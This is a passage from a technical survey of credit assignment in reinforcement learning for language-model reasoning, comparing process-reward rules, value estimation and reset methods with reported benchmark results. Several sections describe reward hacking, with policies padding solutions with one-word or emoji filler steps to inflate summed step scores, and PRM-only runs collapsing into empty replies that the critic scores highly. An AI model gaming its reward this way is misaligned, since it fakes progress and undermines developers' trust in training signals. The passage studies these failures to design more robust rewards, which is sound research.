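The usual update also assigns credit more narrowly than PRIME does. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that the update treats the prefix as fixed, so a token receives only its own log ratio and no credit for the tokens that follow.

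A single token can receive an extreme penalty. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it one in a million, the reward is −13.1. *SAVOR* (2026) describes a remedy by Xie and colleagues (2026) that mixes the teacher's probabilities with the student's before taking the ratio. With equal weights, the reward cannot fall below $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$.

iStar and DistRL use the latest policy as the reference model, so their rewards have the same form, with the implicit PRM as the teacher. DistRL's candidate updates in particular move the policy towards the PRM's next-token probabilities. This could do harm if the critic is a poor problem-solver, as the best one trained by Yuan and colleagues was. Both methods also keep an outcome reward, which pulls the policy back towards correct answers.

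In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees privileged information, such as a worked solution. This removes the need for a larger model, but the results are mixed. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), the standard method brought no sustained gain over the starting checkpoint when teacher and student both had extended thinking on or both had it off. A teacher with thinking on improved a student with thinking off, whether or not the teacher saw the worked solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the method, reports that the same privileged information harmed thinking models and helped instruction-tuned ones. It rates such information as riskier the more it presupposes the solution, because the student may memorise the answer.

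In response, *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) uses the gap between the privileged teacher and the student only to scale the size of each token's credit. The teacher no longer determines whether a token becomes more or less probable.

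## Turning step scores into credit by sum, minimum or difference

A critic scores each step, and the training algorithm uses a rule to turn those scores into credit. The same critic can produce very different policies depending on the rule. *DeepSeekMath* and PRIME add up the scores from a step to the end of the solution. Other rules take the lowest score, cap high scores or take the difference between neighbouring scores.

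Suppose an explicit PRM scores steps from −1 to +1, and the four steps of the failed solution with the lost minus sign score +0.9, +0.8, −0.9 and −0.3. The table shows the credit for each step before subtracting any baseline and without a verifier's reward. In the last column, the policy has added a filler step before step 1, such as a promise to think carefully, and the PRM scores it +0.9.

| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (the mistake) | Step 4 | Filler in front |
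|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | +0.5 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −0.3 | +1.4 |
| Minimum | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Clip at 0.5 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Delta | +0.9 | +0.8 | −0.9 | 0 | +0.9 |
| Clip at 0.5, then delta | 0 | 0 | −1.4 | 0 | 0 |

### How a sum pays for extra steps

Under the sum rule, the filler raises the solution's total from +0.5 to +1.4. Ten such steps would raise it to +9.5, but the answer would still be wrong. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same flaw, in which a few high-scoring steps can make up for incorrect ones.

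The incentive to write more or fewer steps depends on where the scoring scale has its zero. If the PRM gave every step one point less, its ranking of steps would be the same, but every step would lower the sum, and the policy would gain by writing fewer of them. Training a PRM to classify steps does not ensure that its scores have the right zero for summing.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows how quickly a policy can exploit summed step scores. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, adding scores from a PRM with sampled step labels to the verifier's reward. After one pass through the training problems, accuracy on MATH fell from 24.9% to 11.2%, while the verifier's reward alone raised it to 30.6%. The policy had learned to write many short steps, some containing a single word or an emoji, and one such solution had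 a return of 146. Normalising the scores first, as *DeepSeekMath* does, only delayed the decline, with accuracy at 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five.

### The minimum rule in PURE

When developers use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they often rank each solution by its lowest step score. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that training should pursue the same goal. Their method, PURE, maximises

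$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(r_1,\dots,r_n)\big]$$

where $r_i$ is the PRM's score for step $i$. If step $w$ has the lowest score, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w\end{cases}$$

With the minimum, steps before the lowest-scoring step share its score because they led the policy to it. Later steps get no credit because they cannot change the minimum.

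PURE implements this rule without changing the code that sums rewards. It first multiplies each score by a softmax weight that favours low scores:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the worst step keeps its full score and every other step's score becomes zero. $G_t$ is the sum of the transformed scores from step $t$ onward. The weights resemble those of weakest-link pooling, but PURE applies them to the scores of an already trained critic, while weakest-link pooling uses them to train the critic.

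PURE uses $T = 0.1$, which is close enough to zero to reproduce the second row of the table to two decimals. The protection against filler depends on this low temperature, because at $T = 1$ the credits would be −0.41, −0.48, −0.56 and −0.09, and the filler would raise the total from −0.41 to −0.30.

The minimum keeps a solution's return within the range of a single step's score, while the range of a sum grows with the number of steps. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a nine-step solution from training, in which the policy spends three steps thinking about the problem and six trying to solve it. The scores add up to +2.54, although several solution steps are wrong. Under the sum rule, training makes the thinking steps more probable and the faulty solution steps less probable, so the policy learns to think about problems without solving them. The minimum rule makes all nine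 steps less probable.

However, the minimum doesn't locate the mistake any better within a single solution. In the running example, the two sound steps get the same −0.9 as the step that loses the minus sign, much as they would with an outcome reward. Only the steps after the mistake avoid this penalty. The rule also spreads credit unevenly across the steps of a good solution. If the steps of a sound solution score 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9, the exact rule gives the last two no credit, even though one of them states the answer. At $T = 0.1$, the four steps get credits of 0.85, 0.69, 0.28 and 0.17.

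### PURE's results on three models

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. They trained each policy once with only the verifier's reward, once with only the PRM's and once with both. The verifier-only runs had known answers for all the problems, while the combined runs had them for about 800, a tenth of the total.

With summed credit, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at step 25, with or without the verifier's reward. By step 80, its average benchmark score was about 30, compared with 39.5 before training. With the minimum rule, training was stable for over 200 steps, and the runs that used the PRM matched the verifier-only run's accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% as many training steps. This comparison excludes the human labelling used to train the PRM and the computation needed to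 score each solution.

Without a verifier, the minimum rule also eventually failed. At step 270, the PRM's reward rose while the verifier's reward, which Cheng and colleagues recorded but did not use, fell sharply. The same happened in all their PRM-only experiments. An extra step can never raise a minimum, so this rule favours short solutions, and the policy ended up giving irrelevant or empty replies that the PRM scored highly.

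The table gives accuracy in percent, with the means recalculated from the individual benchmark scores.

| Starting model | Training reward | All five benchmarks | AMC23 | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Verifier | 43.8 | 55.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PRM | 45.6 | 60.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Both | 47.6 | 60.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Verifier | 48.3 | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | PRM | 48.3 | 60.0 | 45.4 |
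| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Both | 53.3 | 82.5 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Verifier | 40.6 | 55.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | PRM | 40.3 | 50.0 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Both | 43.3 | 55.0 | 40.4 |

PURE reports an average of 53.3% across five benchmarks with the combined reward, compared with 48.3% with the verifier alone. Almost all of that lead comes from AMC23, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, where the combined reward scores 82.5% and the verifier alone scores 60.0%. PURE's scores on AMC23 are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests that the set has 40 problems and that the gap is nine problems. On the other four benchmarks, the combined reward's lead averages less than a point. The paper also gives an average of 49.3% for the PRM-only run on this model, but that run's five scores average 48.3%, the same as with the verifier alone.

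The results on the other two models are less striking but depend less on AMC23. Without that benchmark, the combined reward still leads the verifier by about 3.5 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 3.4 on the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

All these scores come from greedy decoding, which gives one answer per problem, and from the best checkpoint saved during training. PURE saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, so each mathematics model's score is the highest of ten. Reporting only the best checkpoint also hides the fact that the PRM-only runs failed late in training. A developer without known answers would have to notice the failure and stop training in time.

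### Clip and delta

Gao, Xu and colleagues kept the sum but changed what goes into it. Their clip rule subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$r_k = \min(p_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

where $p_k$ is the PRM's score for step $k$. A step that scores above the threshold earns nothing, so a policy can't gain by adding more of them. A step below it costs something, so weak filler lowers the return. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 turns the scores into 0, 0, −1.4 and −0.8. The penalties still add up, which means that step 4 makes the solution's total worse even though it only carried the mistake forward.

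The delta rule subtracts the next step's score from the current one and gives the last of the $K$ steps no process reward:

$$r_k = \begin{cases} p_k - p_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1\\ p_k & \text{if } k = K-1\\ 0 & \text{if } k = K\end{cases}$$

The example's scores become +0.1, +1.7, −0.9 and 0. The step just before the mistake gets a reward of +1.7, but training uses returns, in which the intermediate scores cancel. The return from step $k$ is $\alpha p_k$ plus the verifier's reward, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the PRM. For the last step, the return is the verifier's reward alone.

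Each step except the last is therefore credited with its own score and the outcome. This is the same as summing the original scores with a discount factor of zero and leaving the outcome undiscounted. The total for a solution cannot exceed $\alpha$ times the highest possible score plus the outcome, so a hundred filler steps add nothing to it. But a filler step still receives its own +0.9, so at any point in a solution the PRM's part of the credit favours safe filler over useful work that might score lower. Applying clip before delta removes this advantage, and only the mistake in the example then gets any credit.

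Gao, Xu and colleagues tested the rules on artificial solutions padded with nonsense or repeated steps. Clip and delta both limited how much padding could increase the return. Subtracting a fixed penalty per step or dividing by the number of steps could still let some padded solutions score higher than the original.

The table gives MATH accuracy for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct in percent, with greedy decoding and with random sampling at temperature 1.

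| Training reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Verifier | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Verifier and summed PRM scores, after one pass | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| Verifier and clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| Verifier and delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| Verifier, clip and delta | 31.4 | 28.2 |

Both rules prevented the collapse, but the PRM then added little to the verifier's reward. Across six Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, combining clip and delta raised MATH accuracy by an average of 0.4 points with greedy decoding and 1.2 points with sampling, compared with the verifier's reward alone. One of the models did slightly worse with greedy decoding. The verifier's reward had five times the weight of the process reward, which limited how much the PRM could help or harm.

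Another way to limit the harm is to remove the process reward partway through training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) tried this with video-editing agents. When the process reward's weight was fixed, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. The average score across three types of task was then 0.568, against 0.559 with outcome rewards alone, so here too the main benefit was avoiding harm.

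### Differences that leave the best policy unchanged

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), another survey, warns that each added reward gives the policy something new to exploit. One kind of added reward comes with a guarantee against this. Ng, Harada and Russell proved it in 1999 for potential-based shaping, which Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, apply to reasoning. A potential $\Phi(s)$ is any function that assigns a number to a state, here a prefix. The shaped reward is

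$$R'_t = R_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where $R_t$ is the original reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

With $\gamma = 1$, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the additions over a complete solution sum to $\Phi(s_{\text{end}}) - \Phi(s_{\text{start}})$. Every solution to a problem starts from the same prefix, so if every finished solution also has a potential of zero, the total addition is the same for all of them. The best policy is therefore unchanged, even if the potential is badly wrong. A filler step may receive a positive addition by raising the potential, but the additions to later steps cancel it.

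Because of the same cancellation, the shaped return from a given step onward is the verifier's reward minus the potential at the start of that step, which is ordinary outcome credit with the critic as a baseline. Shaping therefore changes the average update only if the algorithm discounts or cuts off later rewards, as generalized advantage estimation can do. In that case, errors in the potential can bias the update.

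The guarantee doesn't cover most of the rules above. Delta subtracts the next score from the current one, which is the reverse of shaping, and its total depends on the first step's score. A step's delta reward also depends on what the policy writes next. The usual policy gradient assumes that later actions cannot affect earlier rewards, so an update using delta does not follow the gradient of the total reward.

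### What the theory says about process supervision

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether learning from outcomes really needs more data than learning from step rewards. They consider a fixed dataset of $n$ solutions with $H$ steps each, in which only the total reward of each solution is known. A regression finds step rewards $\hat r$ whose sums best match these totals. An algorithm designed for step rewards can then train on them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated performance of a policy $\pi$ satisfies

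$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

up to a constant factor. $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total under the estimated rewards, $J(\pi)$ is its true expected reward, and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The coverage coefficient $C$ compares how often $\pi$ and the policy that collected the data reach each combination of state and action. It is the largest ratio between the two frequencies.

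The amount of data needed to learn from step rewards depends on the same coefficient, so outcome supervision needs more data than step supervision by at most a factor polynomial in $H$. The theorem assumes that the outcome is a sum of step rewards, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that one fixed policy collected the solutions independently. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that any practical gap between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from the algorithms.

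The result is less reassuring for language models because its proof relies on different solutions passing through the same states. If the estimated rewards were wrong in a way that varied before or after a shared state, the totals would vary too, and the error would show up in the regression. In text, only one path leads to each prefix. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge, in their analysis of DPO, that $C$ then essentially becomes a ratio of probabilities for whole solutions. If training doubles the probability of each of 20 steps, the ratio is about a million. Step labels would face the same coverage problem in this theory, so it gives them no advantage, but its guarantee for outcome labels is also weak.

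Their second result supports differences of value as step rewards. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\mu$,

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where $A^\mu$ is the advantage under $\mu$. Since $J(\mu)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, a policy that maximises the sum of these advantages also maximises the true reward. This holds for any $\mu$, including a weak one. In text, it is potential-based shaping with the value under $\mu$ as the potential.

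The guarantee assumes that the estimated advantages are accurate on average over data covering every state and action a policy might reach, and that training comes close to the optimum. It does not cover training speed, so *Rewarding Progress* has to choose its prover carefully even though any prover is valid in theory.

Action values have no such guarantee. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie construct a problem where the maximum reward is 1 and the policy that maximises summed action values earns at least 1/3 less than the best achievable reward. In the running example, the chances of success after the four steps are 0.6, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.0. These add up to 1.4, so the failed solution would score higher than a correct one-step solution, which would earn 1.0. *Math-Shepherd*'s soft labels estimate these same values, so adding them up as rewards has the same problem.

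### Rewarding the chance that no step has failed

Conditional reward modelling (CRM), the method that Zhang, Shan and colleagues propose, also combines the scores of all the steps, but gives them an explicit meaning as probabilities. It defines a wrong state as one from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer. The critic predicts $h(t)$, the probability that step $t$ enters such a state if no earlier step has done so. The chance that the solution is still sound after step $t$ is then

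$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\big(1-h(k)\big)$$

and the reward for the step is $r_t = \log(1-h(t))$. Over a complete solution of $T$ steps, the rewards add up to $\log S(T)$, the logarithm of the predicted chance of a right answer.

To compare this with the other rules, suppose we convert the example's PRM scores into conditional chances of 0.95, 0.90, 0.05 and 0.35 that each step is sound. The rewards are −0.05, −0.11, −3.00 and −1.05, and the returns are −4.20, −4.15, −4.05 and −1.05. The mistake dominates the total, as it does with a minimum, but every other doubtful step also lowers the total. A filler step with a 0.95 chance of being sound lowers it by 0.05, and padding can never raise it because no step can earn a positive reward.

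Training uses the final answer and the position $z$ of the first wrong state. For a correct solution, the loss is $-\log S(T)$. For an incorrect one, it is

$$-\log\big(1-S(T)\big) - \log\Big[h(z)\prod_{t<z}\big(1-h(t)\big)\Big]$$

The second term trains the critic to identify where a solution went wrong. In a best-of-128 test on MATH-500, accuracy was 56.6% with the term applied to all the available labels and 47.6% with it applied to a tenth of the labels. Without the term, accuracy was 38.2%, below the 44.8% reached by majority voting.

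Zhang, Shan and colleagues derive the reward from potential-based shaping, with $\log S(t)$ as the potential. Shaping's usual guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same doesn't apply here, because the final potential is not zero. Without a verifier there is no original reward, so the policy only maximises the critic's prediction of success. With a verifier, $\log S(T)$ adds a second score for the whole solution, as PRIME's final prefix score does.

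They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 57,000 problems and tested it with greedy decoding on six benchmarks. The means below, in percent, are calculated from their scores.

| Training reward | All six | AIME 2024 | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 43.7 | 30.0 | 46.4 |
| PURE without verifier | 42.2 | 26.6 | 45.4 |
| CRM without verifier | 48.5 | 43.3 | 49.6 |
| PURE with verifier | 46.7 | 23.3 | 51.4 |
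| CRM with verifier | 49.7 | 33.3 | 52.9 |

CRM without a verifier scored higher than the verifier alone, while an ordinary PRM in the same setting produced repetitive output. A large part of CRM's lead comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Adding the verifier to CRM lowered its AIME score by three problems but raised its average on the other five benchmarks, which suggests that AIME scores are noisy. Excluding AIME, CRM alone leads the verifier alone by 3.2 points, and CRM with a verifier leads PURE with a verifier by 1.5. PURE scored 70.0% on AMC23 in this comparison, compared with 82.5% in its own paper, while the verifier alone scored 62.5%.

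An experiment on the form of the reward is harder to interpret. Replacing $\log(1-h)$ with $1-h$ led to reward hacking, and so did taking logarithms of an ordinary PRM's scores. Summing the positive rewards $1-h$ should encourage longer solutions, but solutions became much shorter in both cases. The two variants also have identical scores on four of the six benchmarks, which is surprising for separate training runs.

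### When a minimum is the wrong rule

Taking the minimum step score treats a solution as only as good as its worst step. This suits a proof in which every line depends on the one before, but not a solution in which the policy corrects its own mistake or abandons an approach.

Suppose a solution corrects its own mistake and reaches the right answer, with step scores of +0.9, −0.9, +0.9 and +0.8. The minimum rule gives credits of −0.9, −0.9, 0 and 0. The credits would be the same if the policy had not corrected the mistake and the last two steps had scored −0.3 each, so the PRM does not reward the correction. A verifier's reward of 1 for the right answer raises the corrected solution's credits to +0.1, +0.1, +1 and +1, so the incentive to correct the mistake comes entirely from the verifier.

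The minimum also depends heavily on the critic's worst error. If a PRM wrongly gives a very low score to 5% of sound steps, independently of one another, then 40% of faultless ten-step solutions and 92% of faultless 50-step solutions will contain at least one false alarm. Each false alarm penalises every step before it. With the delta rule, a false alarm affects only the step that was misjudged.

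CRM can allow for corrections in principle, because a mistake that the policy can still repair doesn't create a wrong state, but whether it does so in practice depends on the labels. Zhang, Shan and colleagues used the *Math-Shepherd* data, whose hard labels can mark a recoverable mistake as correct. The critic therefore learns which mistakes the completer could repair, though the policy being trained may be better or worse at repairing them.

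Scoring each step by how much it changes the chance of success handles this case more directly. If a mistake lowers the chance from 0.7 to 0.1 and a correction restores it to 0.7, the two steps get −0.6 and +0.6. The correction is rewarded, but making a mistake in order to fix it earns no net credit because the two values cancel.

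## Estimating the value of a partial solution

To credit a step with the change it makes in the chance of success, a method must estimate that chance before and after the step. The estimate must also change as the policy changes, because a prefix that the policy cannot finish today may be easy for it after more training. PPO's value models worked so poorly on long solutions that many developers switched to group baselines. Researchers have since tried to repair the value model, replace it with estimates from fresh samples, or redesign it.

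### Generalized advantage estimation

PPO combines the value model's predictions with the final reward through generalized advantage estimation (GAE). It starts from the change at a single token, $\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, where $V$ is now the model's prediction and the value after the last token is zero. It then adds the changes at later tokens, shrinking each by a factor $\lambda$ for every token of distance:

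$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

At $\lambda = 0$, a token's credit is the change in predicted value from before the token to after it. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave $R - V(s_t)$, so the value model is only a baseline. The table applies the formula to the four steps of the running example, treating each step as one action. In the lower half of the table, the value model fails to detect the dropped minus sign and still predicts 0.7 after step 3.

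| Value model | $\lambda$ | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (the mistake) | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.60 | −0.10 |
| Exact | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.23 | −0.65 | −0.10 |
| Exact | 1 | −0.50 | −0.60 | −0.70 | −0.10 |
| Misses the mistake | 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.00 | −0.70 |
| Misses the mistake | 0.5 | +0.06 | −0.08 | −0.35 | −0.70 |
| Misses the mistake | 1 | −0.50 | −0.60 | −0.70 | −0.70 |

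A low $\lambda$ works best with an accurate value model. A high $\lambda$ makes the penalty for a mistake less sensitive to the value model's errors, but it also penalizes the sound steps before the mistake.

In practice PPO applies $\lambda$ at every token, usually with a value of 0.95. That value comes from work on simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode. With this value, PPO multiplies a verifier's final reward by $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$ when crediting a token 100 places earlier, and by about $5 \times 10^{-23}$ when crediting one 1,000 places earlier. Nearly all the credit for an early token therefore comes from the value model's predictions for the next few dozen tokens.

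### Why PPO collapsed on long solutions

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) With standard PPO, the solutions became much shorter soon after training began, and accuracy on AIME problems fell. The verifier's rewards did not favor short solutions, so the researchers examined the advantages and found two causes there.

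The first was the value model's starting point. Developers commonly initialize it from a reward model, since both take text as input and output one number. But a reward model is trained to score finished responses, and it gives low scores to early tokens because the response is still incomplete. A value model initialized this way therefore predicts higher values as the text gets longer, even when the solution makes no progress. If its predictions rise by $\varepsilon$ per token, every $\delta_t$ is too high by $\varepsilon$, and with $\lambda = 0.95$ these errors add up to about $20\varepsilon$ in the advantage of any token far from the end. Yuan and colleagues found that earlier tokens had more positive advantages. They argue that this bias trained the policy to cut its reasoning short.

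The second cause was that the reward signal decayed in the value model's own training. PPO trains the value model towards the target $\hat A_t + V(s_t)$. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the target for an early token contains almost none of the final reward and consists mostly of the model's own later predictions. Information about the outcome therefore takes many updates to reach the early tokens, and errors in the later predictions spread to them as well.

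Their method, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), addresses each cause. Before reinforcement learning, they train the value model to predict the actual final rewards of solutions generated by a fixed policy. During reinforcement learning, the value model trains with $\lambda = 1.0$, so its target at every token is the final reward, while the policy keeps $\lambda = 0.95$. They use different values because fitting a value model averages out noise in its targets, but noise in the advantages directly disturbs the policy.

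A value function can bias the policy's advantages when $\lambda$ is below 1, although Yuan and colleagues also derive that any value function can be used there without adding bias. Their derivation removes only the baseline $V(s_t)$. The formula still contains the predictions for later prefixes, which depend on the token being judged, so errors in them can bias the update, as the table above shows.

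The next table gives percent accuracy on AIME problems from two recent years, with a context of about 8,000 tokens. All VC-PPO runs train the value model with $\lambda = 1.0$.

| Method | $\lambda$ for the policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| GRPO | – | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO | 1.0 | 29.4 |

The headline accuracy gain, from 5.6% to 49.0%, compares PPO at this context length with VC-PPO at twice the length. At equal length, the repairs raised accuracy to about 42%. With the longer context, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. This lead was limited to the kind of problem in the training set. On science questions and programming, the two methods scored within a point of each other.

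The amount of value pretraining also affected performance. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, policies scored 20.6% when their value models had 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 steps and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the longest pretraining led to overfitting.

The ablation described as lacking separate $\lambda$ values is hard to interpret because its scores match those of the run with $\lambda = 1.0$ for the policy on three of four measures. It therefore seems to show the benefit of lowering the policy's $\lambda$, but not how much the decay in the value model's targets had hurt performance.

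### Adapting λ to the length of a solution

A fixed $\lambda$ covers a large part of a short solution and a tiny part of a long one. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, from the same ByteDance group, let it grow with the solution's length $l$:

$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

They set $\alpha = 0.05$, which gives a $\lambda$ of 0.95 for 400 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. The weights in the GAE sum then total about $\alpha l$, so the estimate mainly covers about the next twentieth of the solution. For a token that far from the end, the final reward has a weight of about 37%. For the first token, the weight is only about $e^{-20}$, or two billionths, whatever the length. The rule makes short and long solutions rely on the value model to a similar degree, but the early part of each solution depends on the model's predictions as much as before.

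VAPO keeps both of VC-PPO's fixes and adds several changes unrelated to the value model, including an extra loss on correct solutions. The ablations started from Qwen2.5-32B and removed one change at a time. Scores are percentages on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate $\lambda$ values | 33 |
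| VAPO without length-adaptive $\lambda$ | 45 |
| VAPO without wider upper clipping range | 46 |
| VAPO without equal weight for all tokens | 53 |
| VAPO without extra loss on correct solutions | 54 |
| VAPO without repeated sampling of each problem | 55 |
| VAPO | 60 |

Removing the three changes to value estimation caused the largest drops in score, and without value pretraining the policy collapsed as in plain PPO. The 27-point drop from using a single $\lambda$ also supports the second diagnosis in the VC-PPO paper, which its own ablation left unclear.

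Yue and colleagues compare VAPO with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no value model and had reached 50 on the same starting model. VAPO matched that score in 60% as many updates and finished at 60 to 61 in three separate runs. This is good evidence that a value model can work on long solutions, but weaker evidence that it accounts for the ten-point lead. DAPO also lacked VAPO's extra loss on correct solutions, which was worth about six points by itself.

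The advantage shrank when other groups tried these methods on smaller models. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base three times with VC-PPO and three times with GRPO. VC-PPO averaged 50.9% over six mathematics benchmarks, and GRPO averaged 50.0%. Their settings list a single $\lambda$ of 1.0, so they apparently did not use VC-PPO's lower $\lambda$ for the policy. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran VAPO on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models. Over seven benchmarks, VAPO averaged 32.0% on the smaller model and 37.6% on the larger, below GRPO's 35.4% and 38.5%.

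### Sampling continuations instead of predicting

VinePPO, by Kazemnejad and colleagues, drops the learned value model. To estimate the value of a prefix, it samples several completions from the current policy and takes the share that reach a correct answer. A step's advantage is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it. The value estimates are calculated in the same way as soft step labels, except that the completions come from the current policy instead of a separate completer or prover, and no network is trained to predict the values. The estimates are unbiased and cannot become outdated.

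The argument for spending compute on these samples is that PPO's value models ranked steps at close to chance when Kazemnejad and colleagues tested them. Shan and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 on 1,024 problems, using 32 continuations per candidate to establish which was best. A conventional value model, pretrained as in VC-PPO, chose the best of two candidates 60% of the time (chance is 50%) and the best of eight 20% of the time (chance is 12.5%).

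Wang and colleagues tested how well PPO's value model tracks changes in value within a single solution. They estimated the true value at nine points along each solution, using up to 128 continuations per point, then checked whether the model's prediction and the estimate moved in the same direction between neighbouring points. They did so 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. Some of the true changes were so small that even a perfect value model would miss them, but this model's predictions contained almost no information about direction. All runs used $\lambda = 1$, so decay of the reward signal did not cause this.

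Sampling avoids this problem but requires a lot of computation. Shan and colleagues estimate how much for solutions of 2,048 tokens, divided into segments of about 120 tokens, with four continuations averaging 1,024 tokens from each segment. In this setup, the policy writes about 34 extra tokens for every token of the original solution. Training doesn't update the policy on this extra text, which limits the total computation to about 4.3 times that of PPO and nearly eight times that of GRPO. The number of segments and the length of the continuations both grow with the solution, so the number of extra tokens grows with the square of its length. By the same formula, a solution of 20,000 tokens would need over 300 extra tokens for each original token.

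Four continuations also give only a rough estimate. In the running example, the measured change would be −0.6 for the mistake, with a standard error of 0.27, and +0.1 for the first step, with a standard error of 0.35. A few samples can be enough to detect a decisive error, but distinguishing a slightly useful step from a slightly harmful one requires averaging over many solutions.

### Resetting to a single step

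Much of that sampling goes to steps that hardly matter. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) instead samples from one point in each failed solution. Its methods also train the policy on the new continuations, whereas VinePPO uses its continuations only to estimate value.

1. A prompt tells the policy to divide its reasoning into marked steps, and the policy writes a standard GRPO group of solutions.
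2. The algorithm takes a failed solution and selects one of its steps.
3. It keeps the text before that step, and the policy writes a new group of continuations from there.
4. It compares the continuations' rewards with one another, as in GRPO, and updates only the tokens after the shared text.

Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) selects the step at random. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) asks the policy itself to find the first wrong step.

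In the running example, SRPO should keep steps 1 and 2 and resample from step 3, where the chance of success is 0.7. Continuations that repeat the mistake mostly fail and become less likely, while those that keep the minus sign mostly succeed and become more likely. All the continuations share steps 1 and 2, so the new group does not penalize those steps. If the policy wrongly locates the mistake at step 4, the shared text includes the mistake and the chance of success is only 0.1. There is then a 43% chance that all eight continuations in a group fail and provide no training signal.

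Samanta and colleagues support the choice of step with a theorem about Conservative Policy Iteration, an algorithm from 2002 that improves a policy by mixing in a small share of a better one. They call a prefix improvable if some next step has an advantage of at least $\tau$, and write $p$ for the share of visited prefixes that are improvable. Suppose an oracle can identify these prefixes perfectly. Up to constant factors, the guarantees are then:

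| | Samples needed | Guaranteed improvement per update |
|---|---|---|
| Random resets | $1/(\tau^2 p^2)$ | $\tau^2 p^2$ |
| Resets to improvable prefixes | $1/\tau^2$ | $\tau^2 p$ |

If one prefix in ten is improvable, the oracle cuts the number of samples by a factor of 100 and raises the guaranteed improvement about tenfold. The theorem compares guarantees, so the real difference may be smaller. It also assumes that consulting the oracle takes few resources, but SRPO has no oracle and relies on the policy's own judgement.

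That judgement was useful but unreliable. The continuations reached the right answer nearly twice as often when the text before the selected step had no errors. Samanta and colleagues report that SRPO outperformed GRPO and other methods based on self-correction or shared prefixes on ten benchmarks covering mathematics, science, strategy and common sense. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it reached a higher pass rate than GRPO and RRPO and learned two to three times faster. RRPO uses the same kind of second group, so its slower learning suggests that choosing the step well matters in addition to the extra sampling.

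### The step credit already inside GRPO

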